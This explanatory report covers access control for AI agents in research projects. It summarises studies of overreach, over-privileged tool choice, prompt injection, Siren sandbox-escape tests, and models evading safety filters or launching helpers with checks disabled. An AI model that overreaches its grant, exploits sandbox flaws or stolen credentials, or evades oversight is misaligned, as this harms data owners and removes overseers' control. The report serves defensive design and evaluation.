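# Access controls and governance for giving AI systems data and tools in research projects

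## What it means to give an AI system access

Access control for AI agents means deciding what data an AI system may read, what programs and services it may use and what it may change, and enforcing those decisions while it works. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a database, a program that runs code or sometimes a laboratory robot. Computer security has dealt with access for decades, mostly for programs whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. An agent instead receives a goal from a person and chooses the steps as it works. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that two routes to the same goal may use different data and services, so permission for one route might not cover the other.

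A team can track an AI system's access by recording an access grant, which is a decision that a named agent may use named data, tools and actions for a stated purpose and period. The grant's scope is the targets, data and actions it covers.

Controlling agents' access became urgent in 2026 because agents were working alone for longer before standards for supervising them were settled. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reported that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches in its programming agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Later in 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside the test. According to *Agentic AI Security Considerations*, a guide for people who build research workflows, official US guidance on identifying and authorising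 agents was still 12 to 24 months away in early 2026.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself produces only text. To act, it needs surrounding software, called a harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle that the harness runs. The developer first gives the model a list of tools and the form of input that each one takes. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Software outside the model carries out the operation, such as a database query or a file change, and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either makes another request or gives its final answer. Because the model, in Anthropic's words, "never runs anything on its own," the software can block any tool call before carrying it out.

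A research team's control over tool calls depends on who runs the tool. If the team runs it, the team can inspect each call. Anthropic also offers tools that it runs on its own computers, including web search and code execution, and a single request can set off several searches before the team gets a reply. With these hosted tools, the team mostly decides on access once, when it switches the tool on.

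Suppose a research group keeps a table of results in a shared repository, a collection of files that preserves its earlier versions, and a researcher asks an agent to add last week's measurements. GitHub, a company that hosts such repositories, publishes the controls on its own Copilot cloud agent. Under its default settings the task would run roughly like this:

1. The researcher starts the agent. GitHub accepts the request only from someone with write access to the repository, and the agent never receives comments from anyone else.
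2. The model requests the table, and the software returns its contents. The agent's account can read the rest of the repository too.
3. The measurements are on an outside website, so the model requests that page. A firewall determines whether the request gets out. GitHub restricts internet access because the agent could leak what it has read.
4. The model proposes the new rows. The software saves them to one branch, a parallel copy that leaves the main version as it was, and the agent cannot write to any other.
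5. The new version would normally set off the repository's automatic programs, such as tests. GitHub holds these back until a person with write access approves them.
6. A person reviews the change and merges it into the main version. The agent cannot do this, and the researcher who asked for the change cannot approve it either.

The researcher made only the first of these decisions. A colleague made the last two, and GitHub's defaults and the repository administrator's settings had determined the rest before the task existed. Even for one product, the resulting scope needs some care to describe. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says the agent is limited to branches with its own prefix, while GitHub adds that an agent called to an existing proposal can write to that proposal's branch.

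### Ability, instruction, permission and authorisation

When people say that an agent "can" update a table, they may mean any of four things. For example, a laboratory might run its own agent with looser settings than GitHub's.

| | Meaning | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What the model could do, given tools and no obstacles | Write a program that alters or deletes files on any system it can log in to |
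| Instruction | What someone has told it to do | Bring the results table up to date from the data folder |
| Permission | What its credentials let it do | Change any file in all twelve of the laboratory's repositories |
| Authorisation | What the organisation has decided it may do | Add the group's own measurements to the table and submit the change for review |

The data folder might also contain a partner's unpublished readings. An agent that copies them into the table has followed its instruction and used a valid credential, but it has done more than the laboratory authorised. If it then tidies a table in a neighbouring repository, it has also gone beyond its instruction, though the credential still allows the change. The only thing keeping the agent out of the partner's own server is that nobody gave it a password.

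A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that the holder may use it. NIST, the US standards institute, begins its glossary entry for *credential* with "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". The service checks that evidence but usually has no information about the purpose of the request. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly, then issues the agent a credential that authorizes it to send mail but doesn't specify the message or recipient. If the agent writes to Bob, the mail service finds the credential genuine and delivers the message, even though every component has worked as designed.

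They state the condition that failed here as a set inclusion, α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧. P is the approved policy, M(P) is the credentials and checks that implement it, and ℰ(M(P)) is everything those credentials and checks let happen. α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy allows. The condition requires that the policy allow everything the controls let through. The message to Bob violates it because the controls let the message through but the policy doesn't allow it. Controls that block too much satisfy the condition, but they also prevent useful work.

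Anthropic found that 12% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials or access. Each time this happens, someone may be tempted to hand over a broader credential than the task needs, and the easiest one to hand over is often an existing account.

Authorisation can also run out while a credential stays valid. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, and the user receives two items. Checking each credential separately would not reveal the problem, because the limit applies to the whole task. Checking which tools the agent has would not help either, because an agent can be able to call a tool without the grant permitting it to do so. If a grant does not make clear whether a sensitive step is allowed,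 an approval, meaning an explicit confirmation from the user or a designated reviewer, can settle the question.

### Written and enforced limits

A written limit is an instruction that tells the model about a boundary. An enforced limit is one that software, a network or hardware imposes, regardless of what the model tries to do. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the software applies the rules that allow a tool, deny it or require a person's consent, while instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

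The argument for relying mainly on enforcement is that models behave unpredictably. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that the same prompt can produce different outputs, so a model trained never to do something may still do it, with a probability that depends on the input. An attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable gatekeeper gets wrong. Anthropic (2026) reached much the same view in a submission to NIST. It divides an agent into model, tools, harness and environment, and argues that the harness and environment determine how much damage a failure does. A model's mistake causes little harm in a closed environment with few tools, but can cause more when the model has broad access to files and stored credentials. Anthropic sells the model, so the fact that it does not ask customers to rely on the model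 alone is some evidence that it is sincere.

The usual enforced limit is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a program inside it can reach. NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* specifies that the program can use only the resources it is authorised to use. Lecture slides from UT Austin list two questions for any permission system: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? A sandbox addresses the first question, but the second requires someone for the agent to ask and often a monitor, which is a person or program that watches the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block them.

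Enforcement has weak points. The University of Vermont warns its staff that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools and through the programs it starts, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Someone also has to know the right scope before software can enforce it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that page and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write, so the scope should change. Predicting a safe scope from a plain-language request remains a research problem.

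Written limits are still needed. A firewall cannot detect whether a colleague has checked a measurement, so a team that wants only checked measurements in its table has to tell the agent. The team should then treat that instruction as guidance and work out what happens when the agent disregards it.

### Kinds of access and what a team can take back

Permission to read a file and permission to move a flask differ in how much of the result a team can reverse. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools by whether they can only read, write within constraints or write freely, and by whether the agent works in a trusted environment or an untrusted one such as the open internet. The participants also suggested questions for judging a tool's risk, including whether its actions can be reversed.

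Read access carries risks even though reading doesn't change the source. Once an agent has read something, it holds the information, and withdrawing access stops only future reads. An agent can also combine sources it is allowed to read to infer information it isn't. Anthropic describes an agent without access to the personnel system that works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it had permission to open. Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which it treats instructions hidden in the material as orders.

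A team can reverse a write if it has kept the earlier version, and the separate branch in the repository preserves that version. But it is harder to undo what colleagues did with the wrong figures before anyone noticed.

Permission to run code has no fixed scope, because code can read, write and send whatever its environment allows. A reviewer can analyse an ordinary app beforehand and ask why it needs each permission. An agent writes new programs for each task, as Christodorescu and colleagues stress, so the reviewer has no program to analyse in advance. Whether the team can undo the result depends on where the program ran. The team can throw away a disposable sandbox, but not a shared server that holds other people's work.

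Sending information out is the clearest example of an irreversible act, because changing the agent's access afterwards cannot retrieve what a recipient already has. An outbound channel is any route by which information or actions can leave the environment, and tools intended for other purposes can serve as one. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Analysing data on a hosted service also uses an outbound channel, because the service receives the data.

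Physical actions may be impossible to undo. A robotic arm can return a container to its shelf but cannot restore a sample it has used up. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers, Anthropic found a cluster that involved moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories. An automated rating put the cluster's average risk at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, though Anthropic could not tell how many of the calls were simulations.

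In the same sample, 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The 0.8% figure is probably a poor guide for a laboratory. Anthropic's own model classified the calls one at a time, so it would miss a series of individually reversible steps that together had a lasting result. Nearly half the calls also came from software engineering, where keeping old versions is routine.

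### Two settings

AI laboratories and public institutes give agents access so they can learn what a model does, including what it does wrong. Their testers deliberately create conditions in which the agent may misbehave. In hijacking tests that NIST describes, an agent working on a legitimate task encounters data containing an attack that tries to redirect it to a malicious task. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the malicious task. Because the tests examine whether the model behaves well, testers cannot also rely on its good behavior for safety. The enforced limits must contain the agent even if it misbehaves.

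Researchers on a scientific project need sound results from their data or instruments, without surprises. They often use a model that someone else trained, so they control it through its tools, accounts and environment. If the data has a data custodian, the person or body legally responsible for a dataset and for decisions on its use, the researchers need the custodian's consent before an agent opens a file.

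Many projects already automate their analysis with pipelines that read documents, classify them and write the results in an order fixed by a researcher. *Agentic AI Security Considerations* says that new questions arise when a system chooses at run time which documents to read, which tools to call and what to write. It says that most research teams probably have not considered how an agent identifies itself or what it may do, and that their agents run under a shared service account with access to everything that account can reach. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a survey finding, but a team can check its own project in an afternoon by listing what the account can access.

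## The failures to settle before access is granted

Once a team has listed what an agent's account can reach, it has to decide how much of that access to remove. That depends on what could go wrong, and different failures need different remedies. An agent can misread a column of figures however strict the firewall is, and careful instructions won't help much if somebody left the firewall off.

The table describes six failures in the laboratory whose agent keeps a results table up to date.

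| Failure | Example | What would reveal it | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | The agent enters milligrams as grams in a table that it may edit | Comparing the new rows with the raw data | Neither kind of limit reliably. Software can reject errors that someone thought of in advance |
| Prompt injection | A downloaded file contains hidden text telling the agent to post a partner's readings online, and the agent obeys | Checking what the agent read just before it changed course | An enforced limit on what the agent can read or send. A written warning helps less |
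| Overreach | The agent can't find a reading, so it opens a partner's folder that its grant does not cover | Comparing the log of opened files with the grant | An enforced limit, if software can express the scope. A written limit makes overreach rarer |
| Choice of a more powerful tool than the task needs | To change one row, the agent uses an administrator's tool that can rewrite the whole database | Comparing the tool it used with the narrower ones it had | An enforced limit that withholds the tool. A written limit helps somewhat |
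| Misconfigured boundary | The team believes that the agent is offline, but the firewall is off | Testing the boundary before the run | Neither on its own: the enforced limit is the broken part, and the written one may repeat the team's error. A second, separate enforced limit can contain the damage |
| Harm from a permitted action | The agent may publish finished tables, and publishes one that gives away a compound before the patent application | Often only a complaint, because the log shows nothing out of scope | Neither, until someone changes the grant |

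### Telling the failures apart

An agent overreaches when it uses data, tools or actions outside the scope of the access it was granted, without an attacker prompting it to. An agent that confuses milligrams with grams during authorised work has made an ordinary mistake, but one that opens the partner's folder has overreached, even if it only mistyped the folder's name. It is reasonable to treat accidental and deliberate overreach alike when setting access, since the same restricted credential would have stopped both. But a team deciding whether to keep using the model will want to know whether the overreach was deliberate.

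An AI model can overreach when it has trouble completing a task. According to Mint, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an internal model had trouble finding public statistics and then entered non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached personal information or credentials. Mint also reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, had 44 incidents in its database by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. These incidents show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often, because a count of known cases doesn't include the total number of runs.

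Prompt injection is hard to define because agents are supposed to learn from what they read. In a GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent asked to summarise an issue finds that it depends on another and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed the agent's task, probably in a way the user welcomes. Tool manuals change an agent's behaviour in much the same way. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an attack from a useful adjustment by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. But an agent usually has poor information about where text came from. Telling the agent to ignore instructions in files is therefore a weak defence, because it has to follow some of what it reads and can't reliably tell which parts.

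An agent can also use more access than a task needs without exceeding its permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about someone's calendar, which could be answered with a tool that only reads calendars or with one that also opens email and files. If the user has authorised both tools, an agent that picks the broader one breaks no rule and gives the right answer. But if the agent then makes a mistake or receives an injected instruction while it has the broader access, the harm can extend to email and files.

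When a boundary is misconfigured, the people who built the environment are at fault, and the agent may have no way of knowing about the error. In the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models attacked real organisations' systems while, in Anthropic's words, "operating under the false belief" that everything they could reach was in scope. A log of the models' actions would show them doing their assigned exercise. The team would have found the problem sooner by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now says that staff should verify the configuration before every cyber evaluation. If an agent realises that a boundary is open by accident and carries on, there are two failures, the misconfiguration and the agent's overreach.

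Harm from a permitted action is the most awkward of the six failures, because every control appears to have worked. Mint describes a technology reviewer, Matt Robb, whose Meta agent accepted a $600 offer for his keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later found that he had set the permission to "Always", though he had thought the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta said that nothing had breached its privacy controls, and promised a clearer permission prompt. Robb and Meta can both be right, because the software followed a permission that was broader than Robb intended. A research team can make the same mistake by ticking a single box that lets an agent share files.

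### Private data, untrusted material and an outbound channel

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker must be able to put instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a web page or a shared document. The agent must also have access to data worth stealing and a way to send it out. In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, called these three conditions the "lethal trifecta".

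Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing private data this way. If the agent reads only material that the team wrote, the attacker has nowhere to leave instructions. If it has no private data, it may obey the attacker but has no secret to hand over. If it has no outbound channel, it may obey and collect the secret but cannot send it out. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so the rule is more useful than a better warning in the prompt. Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven real attacks on agents, chosen partly to show that attackers needed no sophisticated tools. In most of them, data flowed somewhere that a sound design would not have allowed.

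Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing records as well as sending messages.

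Suppose the laboratory's agent has to compare the partner's unpublished readings with measurements from a public website. If it can fetch any web page, it has all three properties. The team could split the work between one agent that fetches the public measurements without access to the partner's folder and another that does the comparison without an internet connection. This helps, but the second agent still reads a file from the internet, which may contain hidden instructions. The partner's readings are safe from theft only because that agent can't send anything out. If someone later lets it email the finished comparison, an attacker could use those instructions to steal the readings, possibly without anyone having noticed that the public file was untrusted.

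In practice, the rule's weakness is that labels are hard to apply correctly. A shared folder looks internal, but if visitors or outside collaborators can add files to it, its contents are untrusted. Outbound channels are just as easy to miss, as Anthropic's example of a message hidden in a calendar invitation showed. Even behind a firewall that allows only approved sites, an approved site that accepts uploads is an outbound channel. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), reporting on Anthropic's documentation, notes that permission to connect covers the whole destination and not just the operation the team had in mind.

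Some dangerous pairs of properties also pass the test. An agent that reads untrusted pages and can edit a public dataset has only two of Meta's properties, yet an injected instruction could make it fill the dataset with false values. For many research groups, silently corrupted data would be worse than leaked data. An agent that has private data and an outbound channel but reads nothing untrusted also passes, and it can still send a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

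The rule is aimed at attackers. It does little to prevent a unit error or stop an agent from opening the wrong folder, and it assumes that the boundaries work. It can also rule out the task itself. For example, an agent needs all three properties to search the open literature and post queries while it has access to confidential results. The team must then rely on human approval, and Anthropic concedes, according to Exame, that people who are constantly asked for approval start paying less attention to the requests.

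### Agents that pick the stronger tool

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Teams normally apply the rule when they give a system tools. Yang and colleagues tested whether agents follow it when choosing among tools they already have.

The test has 544 scenarios across eight fields, including databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can do the whole job, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool. Two AI models judged whether each scenario met this condition, and human reviewers then threw out doubtful cases. To make the test harder, the lower-privilege tools sometimes return temporary faults, such as connection errors, that are unrelated to permissions. The agent has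 up to five turns and may retry, switch to another lower-privilege tool or move to a higher-privilege one.

Yang and colleagues define the failure in terms of *p*(*t*), the privilege level of tool *t*, and *U*, the set of tools that could complete the task and that the agent has not yet ruled out. Choosing a tool *h* is over-privileged if *U* contains some tool *l* with *p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*), meaning that a less privileged tool that could complete the task was still available.

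Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures of the weaker tools made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but moved to one in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. Those 53 scenarios are just under 10% of the total, and in two-thirds of them the agent had one weak tool left to try. Many human engineers would have lost patience by then, so the measure is strict. Still, connection errors are routine in a laboratory, and it's a little alarming that a bad network could push an agent towards administrator access.

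The kind of privilege also mattered, with most models more likely to use administrator authority or skip a safety check than to act on more users or systems than the task involved. LLaMA-3.1-8B skipped checks in 74.1% of the relevant scenarios and acted on too many users or systems in 28.3%.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests evidently doesn't teach it to use only the privileges a legitimate task needs. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, an existing safety training method, to two small models. On a separate test of harmful requests, the first model's harm score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and the second's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model, and it rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second.

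Written instructions helped more, but not enough. Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer weaker tools and to retry at the same level before moving up, but the effect faded once the weaker tools began to fail. Training targeting the problem did better, cutting the share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B took the stronger tool from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss on general tests.

These percentages don't transfer to real projects, where six interchangeable tools are rare and the narrow tool sometimes can't do the job. The effect of failed calls seems more likely to carry over, since agents run into errors in real projects too. The simplest response is to leave the administrator's tool off the list for tasks that don't need it, which works equally well whether a model's rate is 65% or 5%.

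### Siren and the open door

Yang and colleagues studied choices among authorised tools, while *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) examines what Anthropic's models do when they can leave their scope. Anthropic published the work on 24 November 2026 and now runs Siren on new Claude models before deploying them.

Siren gives a model a routine job in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. The bait outside the sandbox is a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service that would help the model finish. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives the fullest press account of the design. The researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common types of isolation and put one misconfiguration or known flaw in each. They made the flaws easy to find because they were more interested in whether the model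 would use an opening than in whether it could discover one. They made more than 1,700 scenarios from these sandboxes and ran six models through them without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Some jobs could not be finished from inside the sandbox.

The prompts also tempted the model to leave the sandbox by urging it to search thoroughly or stressing that the work was urgent, but they never gave it permission to leave. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that Claude itself wrote and tested these passages, and that AI judges discarded any that were unrealistic or authorised an exit. A second sandbox, cut off from the internet, surrounded the first.

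Siren records three things: whether the model looked or tried to look outside, whether it used what it found, and whether it did so in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 looked outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rates of misaligned use were between 0.6% and 1.6%. The rate was higher for two earlier models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a typical case, according to Clubic, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, having concluded that its task allowed this.

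A team concerned with confidentiality should probably pay more attention to the 21–32% than to the 0.6–1.6%, because an agent should not open a patient record it has no reason to see, even if it does not misuse it.

The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, including bans on reading the host machine's files outside the workspace and on using credentials unrelated to the task. A model that lacked access was to stop and say so. This cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's own summary, which puts the remaining rate for recent models at "about 2% or less". According to Clubic, however, Mythos 5 still reached outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

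A written limit can help a lot, but how much depends heavily on the model. Siren's instructions worked better than those of Yang and colleagues, perhaps because they described a particular environment and gave the agent something acceptable to do when it got stuck. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is loose. Another result in Siren is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers gave models a tool for reporting a hole in the sandbox, attempts to reach outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points.

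They also replayed the episodes of misaligned use through auto mode, a filter in Claude Code that uses another model to check commands before they run. It blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of cases. Clubic points out that the researchers had tuned the filter on those same episodes, which inflates the score, and that they tested only shell commands, while some of Claude Code's file-reading tools bypass the filter. With the rules, the reporting tools and the filter together, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. These protections also led two models to complete about nine percentage points fewer of the jobs they could have finished from inside.

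### Why a baited test gives no everyday rate

Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that Siren's percentages do not estimate how often models misbehave in real use. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the everyday rate in two:

P(misuse in a run) = P(the agent meets an opening and bait) × P(misuse, given the opening and bait)

Every run in Siren contains a temptation to misuse access, so Siren measures only how often agents give in, and only for its own openings and bait. If one ordinary run in 1,000 met a comparable temptation, a 1.6% rate in Siren would mean about 1.6 cases of misuse per 100,000 runs. Nobody knows how often runs in a given project meet such a temptation. It will be more often in a badly maintained environment, and more often still if the agent can't finish the task with the access it has.

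When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The same model misused the bait in 12.7% of Siren's scenarios. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a completion is roughly one response from the model and one Siren scenario can contain many. Monitoring also misses behaviour the monitor doesn't detect, so its figure is better read as a minimum.

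The four recent models, which behaved best, also suspected a test most often. They raised the possibility in their reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Anthropic says it can't tell whether the recent models behaved well because they suspected a test, in which case Siren makes them look safer than they are, or whether training produced both traits. The Russian-language report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) cites O'Rahilly's suggestion that the bias may run the other way, because in other experiments Claude may keep to limits better when it believes a situation is real.

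### Whether good behaviour can replace enforced limits

The fall from 25.8% to about 1% could suggest that sandboxes are a temporary measure, and there is a decent argument for this view. Kaviani expects models to keep getting better at finding unknown flaws in sandboxes, so that safety comes to depend on whether the models refrain from exploiting them. If no sandbox can contain a capable enough agent, the agent's own restraint is the remaining safeguard. Enforced limits also slow work and reduce how much gets finished, as the nine lost percentage points suggest.

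The trouble is that research teams run agents many times. If each run fails with probability *p*, it goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an assumed failure rate of only 1% per run, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th run. A model with a 0.1% failure rate reaches the same 63% after 1,000 runs, which an automated analysis could complete in days. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 runs below 1%, the rate per run would have to be about one in 10,000.

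The formula assumes that runs are independent, but often they aren't. A hundred runs may share one model, one prompt and one misconfigured firewall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the firewall is open, and that every run fails if it is. The average failure rate per run is still 1%, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs drops from 63% to 1%, and when a failure does happen, all 100 runs fail. Anthropic's 2026 test incidents show some of this clustering. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding of six affected runs among 141,006, four of which hit the same organisation. The company's search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. An attacker breaks independence in a worse way, by reusing an input that works.

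For planning, teams should treat 63% as a warning about scale and not enter it in a risk register as a forecast. A team that expects its runs to share a flaw should worry less about the number of failures and more about how much damage that flaw could do.

Good behaviour also doesn't prevent several of the six failures. A model with perfect restraint can still confuse milligrams with grams, and it would have sold Robb's keyboard, since Robb had given permission. Restraint also doesn't help much when the model has wrong information about its limits. In the runs that Willison describes, Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, and a model that believed the prompt had less reason to hold back.

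The damage from each failure also matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani observe that more capable models find more ways out and can take more serious actions once outside. If the failure rate halves while the damage from each failure triples, the expected damage rises by half. The improvement in behaviour may also not carry over to the next model, because its causes are only partly understood. According to Infobae, Anthropic credits part of it to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says that this doesn't fully explain the improvement in Mythos 5.2. A research team that uses a hosted model may have little choice about when the next model replaces it.

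According to Clubic, Anthropic still recommends configuring and patching the sandbox, because the measures it tested only make an escape less likely. Anthropic also warns in its documentation for managed agents, according to Exame, that a blocked agent may try another route.

Better behaviour justifies fewer interruptions. If an agent works on copies in a disposable sandbox with no private data and no outbound channel, the worst it can do is waste a few hours, and a team with a well-behaved model could reasonably let it run without approving each step. That is harder to justify when the same model has write access to the only copy of a dataset, because one bad run in 10,000 would be enough to lose it.

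## Choosing tools, actions and credentials

A team that relies on enforced limits has to decide how tight to make them. The usual answer is least privilege, one of eight design principles for multi-user computers that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

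Two of their other principles support it. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses a request unless someone has granted permission, so a forgotten rule causes a refusal rather than a leak. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including repeated ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies complete mediation to agents by requiring a fresh authorization decision at each tool call, even if the agent received a credential at the start of the day.

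### The argument for applying it to agents

The argument rests on the assumption that an agent will sometimes do something it shouldn't. This is hard to dispute, because even a small failure rate leads to failures over many runs.

It also assumes that an agent's access determines how much harm follows, and that access is growing. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier. This premise doesn't cover harm from permitted actions, such as publishing the wrong table.

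The case for limiting an agent's access in advance also depends on later checks being unreliable. Claude Code's auto mode lets through about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions, and people approve about 93% of the permission requests they see. If these checks were nearly perfect, a team could grant broad access and step in whenever the agent went wrong.

Finally, taking away access that the task doesn't need must be less of a burden than the harm it prevents. This premise is the easiest to dispute, because somebody has to know what the task needs.

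### Whether a team can know what an agent will need

Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, since it may discover a file or choose a tool only after seeing earlier results. An agent asked why last week's measurements look odd might need the calibration records, then the instrument's log, then a maintenance request from March. The team couldn't have listed these in advance, so it would have to guess how much access to grant, knowing that the agent will get stuck with too little and that the restriction will achieve little if the guess is too generous.

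Microsoft (2026) describes how this tends to go wrong. A team gives an agent a broad read role because that is quick, and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. The agent now needs write access, so the team grants something broader than it intended, and nobody revisits the decision.

The objection applies more to reading than to acting. An agent may need any of a dozen files during an investigation, but the researcher usually knows whether the work should end in a report, a proposed correction or a published dataset. The team can therefore let the agent read widely among files that the whole group may see, but limit what it may change or send to a short list. This doesn't work when reading itself is the danger, as with patient records.

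A team can also add permissions during the work. Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's basic role minimal, adding a permission only for the step that needs it, and letting it expire automatically afterward. A wrong guess about what the agent needs then delays the work instead of leaving the agent with permanent extra access.

The objection is right that there may be no single smallest set of permissions. One of Zhou and Zhang's examples is an assistant that can process records on local computers or through a hosted service. Suppose the local plan needs access to 20 files and sends nothing out, while the hosted plan needs only 5 files but discloses them to another company. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so counting permissions won't identify the better plan. Someone has to decide which risk matters more and choose a plan before granting permissions. This is a reason to start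 with narrow permissions and expect to revise them, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant access to the whole account.

### Five levels of restriction

The team wants the agent that updates the laboratory's results table to open a change request in one repository. A change request is a proposal to add the agent's edits to the main version. The agent must not merge the request, because a colleague has to check the figures first. The team can narrow the agent's access at five levels.

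| Level | Setting for this agent | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools it sees | Read a file, save to its own branch, open a change request. No merge tool | A program that the agent writes may reach the repository another way |
| When it may call them | It can open a change request only after the unit checks pass, and only once per task | The checks may miss an error |
| With what arguments | The repository must be the results repository, and the branch must carry the agent's prefix | The proposed figures can still be wrong |
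| How much data comes back | The results table and last week's raw file | The agent keeps what it has read |
| What a sub-agent inherits | A helper that checks units can read those two files and nothing else | Its report may pass on hidden instructions from a file |

Teams need some restraint in choosing which tools an agent can see, because so many are available. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Hiding a tool stops an agent from picking it when a weaker one fails, as agents often did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. But an agent that can run code can still merge without the merge tool if its credential allows merging, so the team also has to restrict the credential. Some services may use one write permission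 for both saving a branch and merging it. In that case, the team needs a rule requiring another person's approval for changes to the main version.

A tool can also change after the team approves it. Anthropic notes that a team can read the code of a locally installed tool and lock its version, but the provider of a remote tool can change how the tool behaves at any time. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

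Rules about when an agent may take an action can depend on what it did earlier. Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. The laboratory could use such a rule to stop an agent from opening a change request in a public repository once it has read the partner's unpublished measurements, even though either action alone would be acceptable.

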